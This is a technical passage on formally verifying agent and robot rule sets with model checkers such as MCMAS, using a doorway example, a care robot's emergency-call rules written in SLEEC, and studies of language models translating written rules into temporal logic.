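An agent whose software fires rules in sequence therefore needs its own stability check. The three-step algorithm is unsuitable because a state may have one successor that leads to a settled state and another that leads into a loop. Qu and Veres suggest using an LTL model checker such as NuSMV to check that every fair run settles. For a small rule set, the programmer can write a fairness constraint for every rule. For a larger one, the checker first looks for a loop without any constraints. If some rule is enabled in the loop but never fires there, the checker adds a constraint for that rule and tries again. Otherwise, the loop is real. Qu and Veres warn that building this procedure into a model checker would take considerable work, and that many repetitions would slow it down.

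SAIL states that MCMAS supports "basic fairness conditions", which may not be enough. In NuSMV's *FAIRNESS declarations*, for example, a basic constraint is a formula that must be true infinitely often on every path the checker considers. Strong fairness requires a rule to fire infinitely often only if it is enabled infinitely often. In Example 2, a basic constraint that *d* is false infinitely often would discard the harmless run that starts with *a* false, because *d* stays unknown in that run.

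The software may also be unfair even if it gives every rule a turn. If it goes through the rules of Example 2 from top to bottom and fires each one whose guard is true at that moment, it settles in 0110 on the first pass. If it goes from bottom to top, it never settles. The guard of line 6 becomes true once in every three passes, but only after the line has had its turn, and it is false again by its next turn. In such a case the programmer has to model the actual order, for instance with an extra variable that records which rule's turn it is.

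The agent language Jason has a similar scheme. According to lecture notes from the University of Liverpool, a Jason agent handles only one pending event in each reasoning cycle. Jason's documentation states that, by default, the agent's intentions take turns, each executing one plan element at a time. If a programmer writes the rules as plans, another intention may therefore change a variable between the guard check and the assignment. Marking a plan as `atomic` prevents other intentions from running in between, but doesn't make all the rules apply together.

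Software that processes rules one at a time can still behave as if it applied them simultaneously, by evaluating all the guards on a saved copy of the state before changing any variables. The faster stability check is then valid, as long as the rules are consistent.

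## Conflicts that depend on other agents

MCMAS has little advantage over an ordinary model checker such as NuSMV for checking the rules of a single agent, since Qu and Veres's encoding has one agent and one action and leaves much of ISPL unused. The rest of the language becomes useful when several agents act in the same place. Their rules can then conflict even if each agent's own rules are consistent.

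### Private variables, visible actions

An agent's protocol lists the actions the agent may take in each local state. When it permits several actions in the same state, MCMAS explores all of them. All agents act at the same time and can observe each other's actions, so one agent's evolution lines can refer to what another agent does.

An agent's variables are private, with one exception. According to SAIL's manual, the environment can have observable variables, which the other agents can read but not change. The environment is an optional extra agent that represents whatever the others share, such as a communication channel or a door. Its `Obsvars` section holds the variables that every agent can read, while the `Lobsvars` line in an agent names the environment variables that this agent can read.

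These restrictions guard against a common modelling mistake. MCMAS rejects any file in which one robot's rule depends on another robot's private variable, because such a rule violates the grammar.

### Two robots at a doorway

Suppose two robots have to pass through a doorway that fits only one at a time. Each has two rules: wait if the other robot is waiting at the door, and go if the way is clear. The two conditions can't both hold at once, so one robot's two rules can't conflict with each other.

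In the ISPL model, the environment records who is at the door:

```
Semantics = SingleAssignment;

Agent Environment
  Obsvars:
    at1 : boolean;
    at2 : boolean;
  end Obsvars
  Actions = {none};
  Protocol:
    Other : {none};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    at1=true if Robot1.Action=approach;
    at1=false if Robot1.Action=go;
    at2=true if Robot2.Action=approach;
    at2=false if Robot2.Action=go;
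  end Evolution
end Agent

Agent Robot1
  Vars:
    pos : {away, door, past};
  end Vars
  Actions = {approach, go, wait};
  Protocol:
    pos=away : {approach, wait};
    pos=door and Environment.at2=true : {wait};
    pos=door and Environment.at2=false : {go};
    Other : {wait};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    pos=door if Action=approach;
    pos=past if Action=go;
  end Evolution
end Agent
```

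The second robot is the same except that it reads `at1` instead of `at2`. Both robots start away from the door. With *r1_door* and *r1_past* as names for two of Robot 1's positions, this formula means that whenever Robot 1 is at the door, it gets through sooner or later:

`AG (r1_door -> AF r1_past)`

The formula is false, and the shortest counterexample has two states:

| State | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Actions | Next state |
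|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | away | away | both approach | 1 |
| 1 | at the door | at the door | both wait | 1 |

State 1 leads back to itself, so the two rows describe an endless run. A counterexample to "sooner or later" needs such a loop, because if a run stops after some number of steps, the robot could still get through later. The actions show that both robots arrived in the same step and have been waiting for each other ever since. In a model with one agent and one action, they would add no information.

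The model has nine reachable states, one for each combination of positions, and the robots block each other in only one of them. If one robot arrives a step earlier, it has left the doorway by the time the other gets there, so a test with real robots could easily miss the problem.

The earlier checks don't find it either. The guard test finds no conflict, and a stability check would accept the blocked state because nothing in it changes any more. MCMAS's `-k` option, which searches for deadlocks, may also miss it, because waiting is a permitted action and gives the state a successor.

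One repair is to give Robot 1 priority by replacing its two lines for the door with `pos=door : {go};`. If both robots arrive together, Robot 1 goes and Robot 2 follows a step later. Letting each robot choose freely between going and waiting is worse, because both may go at once.

This example is only a partial answer to the objection that NuSMV would be enough. The formula is ordinary CTL, so a programmer could describe both robots in a single NuSMV model and find the same loop. ISPL makes the model easier to write and mistakes less likely. It also allows formulas about knowledge and strategies, which CTL cannot express.

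### What an agent knows

The formula `K(Robot1, p)` means that Robot 1 knows *p*. It is true in a state *s* if *p* is true in every reachable state where Robot 1's own variables and the environment variables it can observe have the same values as in *s*.

Suppose Robot 1 is at the door and the way is clear. Robot 1 cannot distinguish between two reachable states, one in which Robot 2 is still away and one in which Robot 2 has already passed. It therefore knows that Robot 2 is not at the door, but not whether Robot 2 is still to come. This is true even if Robot 1 saw Robot 2 pass a moment ago, because knowledge depends only on the current values of the variables. A robot needs an extra variable to remember past events.

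Knowledge formulas can refer to other agents' knowledge. In an example from the manual, a sender keeps transmitting a bit over an unreliable channel until the receiver's acknowledgement arrives. MCMAS confirms that once the acknowledgement has arrived, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. A second formula, that the sender will eventually know this, is true only with a fairness condition requiring the channel to work in both directions infinitely often, because the channel could otherwise fail forever.

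### Whether an agent can keep its rules regardless of the others

A programmer may also want to know whether a robot *can* keep its rules, whatever the others do. In ISPL, the formula `<r1> G p` means that the group *r1* has a strategy, a way of choosing its actions, that keeps *p* true forever regardless of what the other agents do. The programmer defines the group, which here contains only Robot 1. With F instead of G, the formula means that the group can make *p* true eventually.

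The protocols in the doorway model contain the robots' rules, so a robot can't break them and has no choice to make at the door. Before the model can be used to check strategies, its protocols need to allow everything a robot is physically able to do, which at the door means going or waiting, and the rules need to move into the formulas.

Suppose that if both robots go at once, they collide and neither gets through. With both robots away at the start, MCMAS should give these results:

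| Formula | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `<r1> G !crash` | Robot 1 can always avoid a collision | true |
| `<r1> F r1_past` | Robot 1 can make sure that it gets through | false |
| `<both> F both_past` | together, the robots can make sure that both get through | true |

Robot 1 can avoid a collision by never going, but it can't guarantee that it will get through, because Robot 2 might arrive at the same time. If Robot 1 then goes, Robot 2 might go too, and if Robot 1 waits, Robot 2 might wait forever. So a rule to avoid collisions and a rule to get through are compatible only if Robot 2 cooperates, which is useful to know if somebody else programs Robot 2.

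Questions of this kind are common in security. The tutorial *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Dima and Jamroga, 2022) describes a system's functionality as authorised users' ability to complete certain tasks, and its security as unauthorised users' inability to do so.

### Choices that rest on what the agent can see

These formulas can give a misleading answer if the right choice depends on something the agent can't observe. Suppose both robots are at the door, and Robot 2 has a private variable *eager*. Robot 2 goes at the next step if *eager* is true and otherwise waits forever.

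| Robot 2 | Robot 1 goes | Robot 1 waits |
|---|---|---|
| eager | collision | Robot 1 can follow in the next step |
| not eager | Robot 1 gets through | both stay blocked |

Robot 1 has a right action in each case, so `<r1> F r1_past` is true with the default settings. But Robot 1 can't see *eager*, so it would have to guess which case it is in. The default is unsuitable here because it assumes that agents can observe the full state.

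A strategy is uniform if the agent takes the same action in all states that look the same to it. With the option `-uniform`, MCMAS considers only uniform strategies, and the formula becomes false because going fails if Robot 2 is eager and waiting fails if it isn't.

A person in this situation would wait a moment and go if the other still hadn't moved. Robot 1 can't do this because it has no variable recording that it has waited, so after waiting it sees exactly what it saw before. If the programmer adds a Boolean variable *waited*, which becomes true after one step of waiting, Robot 1 can tell the two situations apart. It can then wait once and go if Robot 2 is still there, so the formula is true again.

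Uniform strategies can be slow to check. The MCMAS option `-uc` sets how often it prints the number of strategies processed, which suggests that it goes through them one at a time. An agent with two possible actions in each of twenty local states has 2²⁰ uniform strategies, about a million. By default, `-uniform` also restricts the other agents to uniform strategies. This could exclude some of their behaviour, so when checking what one robot can do *whatever the others do*, it is safer to name only that robot's group with `-ufgroup`.

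### Rules that an agent can break

An agent may break its rules because of a fault, or because its owner has programmed it to. In *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, Lomuscio and Sergot (2003) developed a framework for modelling such violations. They argue that in areas such as e-commerce, where parties with competing interests program the agents, it is unrealistic to assume that every agent will follow the protocol. They divide each agent's local states into green states, which are allowed, and red states, which are not.

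ISPL adopts this division. The programmer describes the red states in a section called `RedStates`, and all other states are green. The condition can mention only what the agent itself can observe. For the doorway, with both robots free to go or wait, Robot 1 needs a Boolean variable *broke*, initially false, and these additions:

```
  RedStates:
    broke=true;
  end RedStates

  -- in the Evolution section:
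    broke=true if Action=go and Environment.at2=true;
```

If Robot 1 goes while the other robot is at the door, its state becomes red and stays red. The extra variable is necessary because ISPL colours only states, whereas this rule forbids an action. *A unified logical framework* builds on Sergot and Craven's "coloured transition systems", which also mark the steps between states as green or red.

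The operator `O(Robot1, p)` means that *p* is true in every reachable state in which Robot 1 is green. For the doorway, this gives:

| Formula | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `AG Robot1.GreenStates` | Robot 1 never breaks its rule | false |
| `<r1> G Robot1.GreenStates` | Robot 1 can always keep its rule | true |
| `O(Robot1, !crash)` | there is no collision as long as Robot 1 has kept its rule | true |
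| `O(Robot1, AG !crash)` | if Robot 1 has kept its rule so far, there will never be a collision | false |

The third result shows that the robots don't collide as long as Robot 1 obeys, even if Robot 2 ignores its own rules. The fourth formula is false because Robot 1 may have kept the rule so far and still break it in the next step. The operator O requires Robot 1 to be green only in the state where the checker evaluates *p*, not in later states. The original framework left time out, so this problem arises only when it is combined with CTL.

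Lomuscio and Sergot warn against reading O as "it is obligatory that". An O formula is true for anything that happens to be true in all green states. If the light above the door is always on in the model, `O(Robot1, light_on)` is true although no rule requires Robot 1 to keep it on. An O formula also has the same value in every state of the model, so it can't express a duty that begins at some point, such as a duty to wait once the other robot has arrived. The programmer has to put the condition inside the formula, as in `O(Robot1, r2_door -> p)`.

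The framework assumes that each agent has at least one green state, since otherwise both `O(Robot1, p)` and `O(Robot1, !p)` would be true. Checking whether an agent can reach a green state is another way to find contradictory rules. If the red states cover every violation of every rule and `EF Robot1.GreenStates` is false, there is a starting state from which Robot 1 is always in violation, whatever the agents do.

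Lomuscio and Sergot also introduced an operator for what an agent knows assuming that other agents are functioning correctly. The MCMAS manual lists no such operator, but a programmer can write `K(Robot1, Robot2.GreenStates -> p)` for a single other agent. For example, Robot 1 might be able to rule out a collision only if it assumes that Robot 2 obeys its rules.

All these checks require a model of the other agents, which may not exist if agents from different owners can join at any time. *Runtime Verification of Deontic and Trust Models in Multiagent Interactions* (Osman, 2008) proposes that an agent run a small model checker before it joins an interaction. The checker needs a description of the interaction and a list of constraints for each participant (for example, that a buyer can't pay by credit card), but it doesn't need the participants' programs.

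### Checking the agent program itself

An ISPL model is written separately from the agent's program, so the two can differ. AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) avoids this by checking the program itself. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built it on Java PathFinder, a model checker that goes through every possible execution of a Java program (*Model checking agent programming languages*, 2011). An interpreter written in Java runs the agent's program, and AJPF explores what the agent can do.

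The formulas combine LTL with statements about an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions, and about facts in the environment. A programmer could check, for example, that a robot never intends to enter a doorway unless it believes the way is clear. AJPF can also check a system whose agents are written in different languages. Dennis and colleagues combined three languages, and took about a week to write and debug the interpreter for one of them and two weeks for another.

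The tool doesn't cover one agent's beliefs about another's beliefs, which MCMAS can approximate with nested K operators. Users still have to model the agents' environment in Java. The tool's developers acknowledge that it is slow. One of their examples, in which a manager hands out tasks, had up to six agents.

The timing of checks also matters for contradictory rules because AJPF, to save time, generally checks a property only at the end of a complete reasoning cycle. If one rule sets a variable to true and another sets it back to false within the same cycle, the contradiction may no longer be visible when AJPF checks. The programmer would have to record it in an extra belief for AJPF to detect it.

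A later method from the same group does not model the outside world. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher, Veres and colleagues check one agent at a time. They work out from the agent's program which percepts it can receive, then have the model checker try every combination. They prove that the agent never believes something bad is happening, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. Faulty sensors can't invalidate such a result, but it doesn't show whether the agent's beliefs are correct. They then combine the results for the individual agents by logical deduction.

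The doorway example shows how that last step can fail. Checked alone, each robot gets through if the other leaves the door. These two results don't prove that either robot ever gets through, because each depends on the other. If Robot 1 has priority, it always gets through, whatever Robot 2 does. Robot 1 then leaves the door, so Robot 2 gets through as well.

### The cost of more agents

Checking agents together takes a lot of computation because the number of combined states multiplies with each added agent. Dima and Jamroga's tutorial has an example in which a coercer tries to make people vote for a particular candidate. The model has 15 states with one voter and 225 with two. At that rate, ten voters would give about 577 billion. The tutorial covers ways to shrink such models, then STV (Strategic Verifier), a checker for strategic abilities. Other checkers for multi-agent systems include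 MCK and VerICS.

Sometimes a small model is enough to check a property for any number of agents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with robots that each move along their own track. Each robot is supposed to stop in a target area between positions 2 and 4. Its sensor can be wrong by one position, so it halts as soon as the sensor shows 3 or more. They checked whether a robot that has halted knows that every other robot is in the target area. With 90 robots, this property covers 8,010 ordered pairs, and MCMAS had not finished building the model after an hour.

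MCMAS-P, an extended version of MCMAS, built and checked a model with two robots in under 0.1 seconds, and the result holds for any number of robots. The property mentions only two robots at a time, and all robots are identical, so it doesn't matter which two the checker uses. Adding more robots doesn't create any new behaviour for these two, and an extra robot can copy what one of them does. The checker therefore needs only as many robots as the formula mentions.

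The method can also prove that a property fails. For example, a model with two robots was enough to show that a robot that has halted doesn't generally know that the others have halted too, because their sensors may show different values.

The proof holds only if all agents are built from the same template and each action involves either a single agent or all of them. The formula may contain only statements about all paths, and it may not use the next-state operator, which would make it possible to count the agents. Without such restrictions, no algorithm can solve the problem in general. Of the two conflict tests, the guard test has a suitable form, `AG ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂)`, but the successor test doesn't, because it needs EX.

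The doorway example doesn't meet the conditions, because each robot reacts to a specific other robot. The property that a robot at the door eventually gets through mentions only one robot, so the method would use a model with one robot. That robot would always find the way clear and go through, so the check would miss that two robots can block each other forever.

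## What is lost when written rules become Boolean rules

The rules in the earlier sections were already in the form MCMAS needs. Rules for real robots usually start as sentences, with exceptions, deadlines and words that nobody has defined. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give two for a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home:

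- If a person is lying on the floor, the robot calls emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call for four minutes.
- If the smoke alarm goes off, the robot calls emergency support within two minutes.

SLEEC is a language for writing an agent's rules, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. It has its own words for exceptions and deadlines and its own checking tools. ISPL, the input language of MCMAS, has only Boolean variables, lists of named values and whole numbers within a fixed range, so a programmer who wants to use MCMAS has to build everything else, including exceptions and deadlines, from these.

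### Exceptions and priorities

Without the deadlines, a phrase-by-phrase translation of the first sentence gives two rules:

- `fallen → call`
- `fallen ∧ ¬agrees → ¬call`

If someone falls and refuses help, both rules are enabled and the guard test reports a conflict over *call*. This is a false alarm, because the word "unless" already gives the refusal priority. Writing that priority into the guard of the weaker rule removes the conflict. The rule becomes `fallen ∧ agrees → call`, and the two guards can no longer both be true.

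*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) rewrites every rule this way before checking it. Under one of its rules, a robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is underdressed. The rewritten rule applies when there is a request *and* the user is not underdressed.

Adding the smoke rule, `alarm → call`, produces another conflict when the alarm goes off and a person on the floor refuses help. This conflict is real, because the written rules include no order of priority. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority in the robot's running software, which changes the ban to `fallen ∧ ¬agrees ∧ ¬alarm → ¬call`. A programmer shouldn't add such a condition just to remove the warning, since it determines when a robot may override a person's refusal.

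Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. In a rule from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), the robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. The part about the curtains becomes three rules:

- `ask ∧ ¬undressed ∧ ¬distressed → open`
- `ask ∧ undressed ∧ ¬distressed → ¬open`
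- `ask ∧ distressed → open`

Each new exception adds a rule, and the exception's negation goes into the guard of every earlier rule. The guards contain two exception conditions in total with one exception, five with two, and 65 with ten. A computer can easily handle this, but a person editing the guards by hand can easily miss a condition. It is safer to store the exceptions as a list and let a compiler write the guards.

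In these guards, the last exception overrides the rest of the rule whenever it is true, which appears to be how Calinescu and colleagues define it. A reader could also take that exception to apply only to users who are undressed. This makes no difference for the curtains, because either way, the robot opens them for a distressed user who is dressed. But if the sentence ended with "in which case the robot calls a carer", the robot would call a carer for that user under the first reading and open the curtains under the second.

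Some earlier formalisations treat "unless" as "or", so "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" becomes "the robot opens the curtains or the user is undressed". This version allows the robot to open the curtains in front of an undressed user. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* adds that the "or" reading leads to logical inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions, because "p or q or r" is not equivalent to "p or q, and p or r".

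### A refusal and no answer

The variable *agrees* has only two values, but a person on the floor may agree, refuse or not respond at all. Calinescu and colleagues point out that an unconscious person cannot agree, so their rule forbids the robot to call for help in the case where help matters most. They add a condition that limits the ban to people who are responsive:

| Person on the floor | Original rule | Repaired rule |
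|---|---|---|
| agrees | call | call |
| refuses | do not call | do not call |
| does not respond | do not call | call |

The repair also requires giving the robot a way to find out whether the person is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. A search for conflicts would not have revealed the problem, because the original rule contains no contradiction.

In ISPL, the programmer could instead give *agrees* a third value, `Unknown`, for a person who does not respond. With the guard `fallen=true and agrees=True`, the robot would then do nothing for that person, though no rule would forbid it to call. Replacing `agrees=True` with `!(agrees=False)` makes the robot call. That form was a mistake as a translation of an ordinary "not" because it is also true for unknown values, but here the robot should call when the person does not respond.

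### Deadlines and counters

A Boolean rule acts as soon as its guard is true, and a step in the model is one round of inference, not a minute. Leaving out the times can make the check report a false conflict or miss a real one. If the alarm goes off three minutes after the fall, the robot can wait a minute for the ban to end and still call in time, but the untimed rules conflict as long as *fallen* is true. If the programmer makes *fallen* true only at the moment of the fall, the check misses the real conflict that occurs when the alarm goes off a minute later.

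The usual remedy is to add a counter. In this excerpt, each step stands for one minute. The environment chooses freely among four actions: `quiet`, `fall` (a person falls and refuses help), `alarm` and `both`.

```
Vars:
  ban : 0..4;   -- minutes for which calling is forbidden
  due : 0..2;   -- minutes left to call about the smoke
end Vars

Evolution:
  ban=4 if Environment.Action=fall
           or Environment.Action=both;
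  ban=ban-1 if ban>0 and !(Environment.Action=fall
           or Environment.Action=both);
  due=2 if due=0 and (Environment.Action=alarm
           or Environment.Action=both);
  due=due-1 if due>0 and ban>0;
  due=0 if due>0 and ban=0;
end Evolution
```

The last line means that the robot calls as soon as it is allowed to. The rules contradict each other if the ban lasts at least as long as the time left for the call, so the programmer defines `clash if Robot.due>0 and Robot.ban>=Robot.due` and checks `AG (!clash)`. The formula is false. If the alarm goes off at the same time as the fall, *ban* is 4 and *due* is 2, so the robot can't call in time.

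In this model, the conflict arises if the alarm goes off within two minutes of the fall. Calinescu and colleagues give three minutes, but they describe the ban as lasting three minutes in their explanation and four in the rule itself. They suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which works if each fall sets it off only once. But in the model, the environment can choose `both` and then `fall`, which renews the ban in the last minute before the deadline. The programmer therefore has to find out whether the robot's sensors report a person still on the floor as a new fall.

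Counters multiply the number of states. The two above have 5 × 3 = 15 combinations of values. Measuring in seconds raises this to 241 × 121 = 29,161, and any other variables multiply it further. The encoding grows only from five binary variables to fifteen, but the search for reachable states may need hundreds of steps instead of a few. Coarser units shorten the search, and they don't hide conflicts if the programmer rounds bans up and deadlines down, though this rounding can cause false alarms.

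Some rules combine very different time scales. Calinescu and colleagues mention consent, which may need renewing only after days or weeks, whereas a robot processes sensor data in fractions of a second. A counter that measures a week in tenths of a second needs more than six million values. It is better to represent long periods with a Boolean variable such as *consent_valid*, which software outside the model updates.

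A counter can also leave its range. Suppose the programmer counts upwards with `waited : 0..4` and the line `waited=waited+1 if fallen=true`. When `waited` is already 4, this line would raise it to 5. MCMAS then cuts the result to some value inside the range instead of stopping with an error. If that value is low, the count starts again and the deadline never passes, so a check for missed deadlines could find nothing wrong. According to SAIL's manual, the option `-a` searches for a reachable state where this can happen and, with `-c`, prints a run that leads there. Adding `and waited<4` to the guard prevents the problem.

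### Words that exclude each other

Suppose the robot should keep moving when the smoke alarm goes off, so that it can lead people out, and stand still when someone is on the floor, so that nobody trips over it:

- `alarm → keep_moving`
- `fallen → stand_still`

A reader can see that these rules clash if both conditions hold. The guard test misses the clash because the two rules set different variables. MCMAS treats *keep_moving* and *stand_still* as unrelated names, so both can be true.

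The programmer can add the rules `keep_moving → ¬stand_still` and `stand_still → ¬keep_moving`. If the alarm goes off while someone is on the floor, both variables become true in the first step, and in the second step the new rules contradict the old ones. Ten actions that all exclude one another form 45 pairs and need 90 such rules. One variable with a list of values, such as `motion : {moving, still, turning}`, is simpler because it can have only one value at a time. Two rules then conflict if they give it different values.

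Neither remedy helps if nobody notices that two terms conflict. Feng and colleagues describe a robot that has to protect patients' privacy and also allow for claustrophobia. These goals conflict when a patient insists on keeping the curtains open while being dressed. A model with the variables *privacy* and *claustrophobia* shows no conflict until someone specifies that privacy requires closed curtains.

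One way to find such gaps is to list every pair of actions that the rules can require and check whether a robot could do both at once. Unlike a search for conflicts, this needs someone who knows the robot. Adding a rule that two actions can't happen together causes false alarms if the robot can in fact do both. For example, a robot that can turn its head while standing still needs no such rule for *turning* and *still*.

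### Vague words

*interwhen* (2026) describes a system for checking the reasoning of language models against written policies. It gives "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as examples of instructions that are hard to check. Before MCMAS can check such a rule, someone has to replace the vague words with a condition that is either true or false.

The Boolean definition chosen for a vague word can determine whether the model checker finds a contradiction. Suppose a care robot must wake the user at seven for medicine but must not wake anyone at an unreasonable hour. These rules conflict every morning if "unreasonable" means before eight, but not if it means before seven.

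The programmer can leave the limit open by declaring a variable that no rule changes, such as `earliest : 5..9`, and leaving it out of InitStates. MCMAS then tries all five limits. If it finds no conflict, the rule writers can choose any of them. Otherwise, the counterexample shows a limit that causes a conflict, here eight or nine.

Broad principles lose more than vague adverbs do when they become Boolean rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe how a team turns a principle into something a robot can measure. To stand in for respect for human autonomy, the team uses asking for assent, which it connects to the robot's voice recognition. The model then represents autonomy as one Boolean variable, whose value depends on whether the robot understood the answer. People may also disagree about what a principle requires, and the check can't show whose interpretation is right.

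### What a clean result covers

When MCMAS reports no conflict, the result covers only the variables, starting states, time units and exclusions that the programmer put into the model. An empty rule set also passes the check, and so does the rule that abandons an unconscious person, if no other rule requires a call. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can say what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and they list how to tell when a rule set has enough exceptions as an open problem.

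The robot may also fail to follow good rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the engineers had mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. A person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal. The robot carries on for three minutes before abandoning the task, then calls for help two minutes later. This exceeds the four-minute limit, even though the person agrees to the call. The rules are the same as before, so checking them alone cannot reveal this fault. A tool found it by comparing the rules with a formal model of the robot's design.

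A controller that learned its behaviour from examples may have no design to compare with the rules. Calinescu and colleagues propose training it on situations labelled as following or breaking the rules, and running the rules beside it as a guardrail that restricts its actions. The guardrail can block a forbidden call, but guaranteeing a required one is harder, because the guardrail can't react to a person on the floor if the robot's cameras miss them.

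Even if the robot obeyed every rule, it might still be unacceptable. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that SLEEC rules specify how a system responds to particular conditions, not its overall goals. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates such rules into logic for automated reasoning, still calls an ethical review of the whole system essential.

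### Language models as translators

Translating rules by hand takes time and requires someone who knows the formal language, so several research groups have tried language models instead. Their results suggest that the models usually recognise the facts in a sentence but often get the logical relations between them wrong.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested this by having the models translate 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems into LTL. The models identified individual conditions well but struggled to combine them, especially when the sentence only implied the timing. In one example, GPT-4o treated "unless" as a simple "not", although the requirement meant "until a condition occurs". For the care robot, the two readings differ if a person refuses help and agrees a minute later. If the robot considers only the first answer, the ban lasts its full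 four minutes, but under the "until" reading it ends when the person agrees.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) is more optimistic. It tested current models with a few worked examples and no special training, and found them already accurate enough to be useful in practice. The models did best when a sentence divided clearly into a trigger, a response and a time span. Difficulty ratings did not reliably predict accuracy, since all the models got perfect scores on one requirement rated as hard. On another, they often reversed the two sides of the if-then.

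The study measured success with pass@k, which counts a requirement as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. This measure is generous for practical use, because a team without the correct formula can't tell which attempt is correct.

Reversing an if-then rule changes its meaning. "If someone has fallen, the robot calls for help" becomes "if the robot calls for help, someone has fallen". The reversed version, checked as a formula, is true of a robot that never calls for help. If it is written as a rule in ISPL, the robot concludes that someone has fallen because it has called for help. The reversal also removes a rule that sets *call* to true, so a conflict over *call* may disappear from the results.

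*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) comes closer to what MCMAS needs. It translates sentences into ATL, the logic used in formulas such as `<r1> G !crash` to state what a group of agents can achieve. No suitable training data existed, so the researchers built a dataset and had experts validate it. Small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, trained on these examples, did as well as strong commercial models that had seen only a few of them. The researchers graded the translations with another language model, chosen because it agreed best with the experts. They also connected the translator to an existing model checker, so users can ask questions in ordinary language.

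Such a tool translates the user's question but not the agents' rules, so the user still needs a correct model to check the question against. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) presents a method for generating the rules from short descriptions. The resulting specifications define how agents' actions change a situation and when an agent may act. They are written in the Run-Time Event Calculus, a language for monitoring systems while they run, so they would have to be translated again before MCMAS could check them.

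Amazon already uses a similar method for written policies. According to *VERAFI* (2025), its Automated Reasoning checks turn policies into formal rules and store each rule with a version in ordinary language. A reader can compare the two, but a mistake in the formal rule may be hard to see if the ordinary-language version is right.

### Catching a wrong translation

The easiest check is whether the formal rules make sense on their own. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an AI agent's instructions into access rules. A conventional program rejects rules with syntax errors, unknown names, contradictions or no real effect. A language model then compares the remaining rules with the original instructions, and the system revises the rules until they pass both checks.

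A conventional program can't check whether a well-formed rule has the intended meaning. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows this with a formula in which a translator has written "less than" instead of "greater than". A solver, which looks for values that make a formula true, finds them for both versions and reports the same result. Likewise, the care robot's model would still be valid ISPL with `ban<due` in place of `ban>=due`.

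*Beyond Solver Verdicts* therefore uses the solver to check whether the translation and a correct reference formula imply each other. This is a much stronger test, but it needs the correct formula, which a team translating new rules doesn't have. The researchers used the results of these tests to train a model that scores a translation against the original text, without a reference formula.

That score is again the judgement of a learned model. *Position* (2026), which argues for formal checks, objects that such judges can make a result only probable, and that even strong ones accept too many wrong answers to meet the paper's 1 percent limit. The same objection applies to the language model that compares access rules with instructions. *interwhen* uses Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, to verify the programs that language models write from a policy. A proof can show that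 a program satisfies a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the policy.

A language model can explain formal rules in plain words, but its explanation may be unreliable. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that models explain cloud access policies fluently but can't reliably reason about their exact meaning, even when the specification is the model's own explanation. Their tool first works out exactly which requests a policy allows, then uses a language model only to simplify the description. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest task, which involved changes to policies, from 39 to 93 percent.

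The same idea works for a small rule set in MCMAS. The table shows what the rules do when a person agrees, refuses or doesn't respond, and a carer can correct it without reading any logic. The programmer can then turn each row into a formula. The formula for the last row is `silent_fall -> (AF call_true)`, where *silent_fall* means that an unresponsive person is on the floor. It is false for the original rule and true for the repaired one. It is also false if the translator has reversed the if-then, because the robot then never calls.

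## Checks on rule sets written for real systems

Feng and colleagues checked 233 rules for nine systems, including a care robot, a forest drone and a system that monitors drivers' attention. As far as they knew, this was the most extensive collection of such rules to date. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers had written the rules and reviewed them by hand. The check still found 20 conflicts, all of which the rule writers accepted as real.

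The rules were in SLEEC, the language of the care robot's rules in the previous section, and the tool was not MCMAS. The two main ways to check SLEEC rules are to compare them in pairs with a model checker or to examine the whole set at once with a logic solver.

### Events, measures and exceptions

A SLEEC specification begins with definitions of events, measures and constants. An event, such as a fall or a call for help, happens at one instant, and its name starts with a capital letter. A measure is a value the agent can look up at any time, such as the air temperature. A constant can stand for a number that depends on where the agent is used or what its user prefers.

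Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, explain the language with a firefighting drone, which films a warehouse and reports to a human operator. They designed the notation with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who strongly preferred "unless" to an if-then-else form, particularly for rules with several exceptions. Three of the drone's rules, here with descriptive names, are:

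- warning rule: `when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds`
- stay-away rule: `when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes`
- camera rule: `when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35`

The warning rule is there so that bystanders know the drone is filming them. The stay-away rule protects operators, who may be at the drone's base, from the noise. The camera rule requires the drone to sound its alarm when filming starts, or to fly home instead if someone is nearby. The drone need not do either above 35 °C, because the heat suggests a fire, which matters more than a bystander's privacy.

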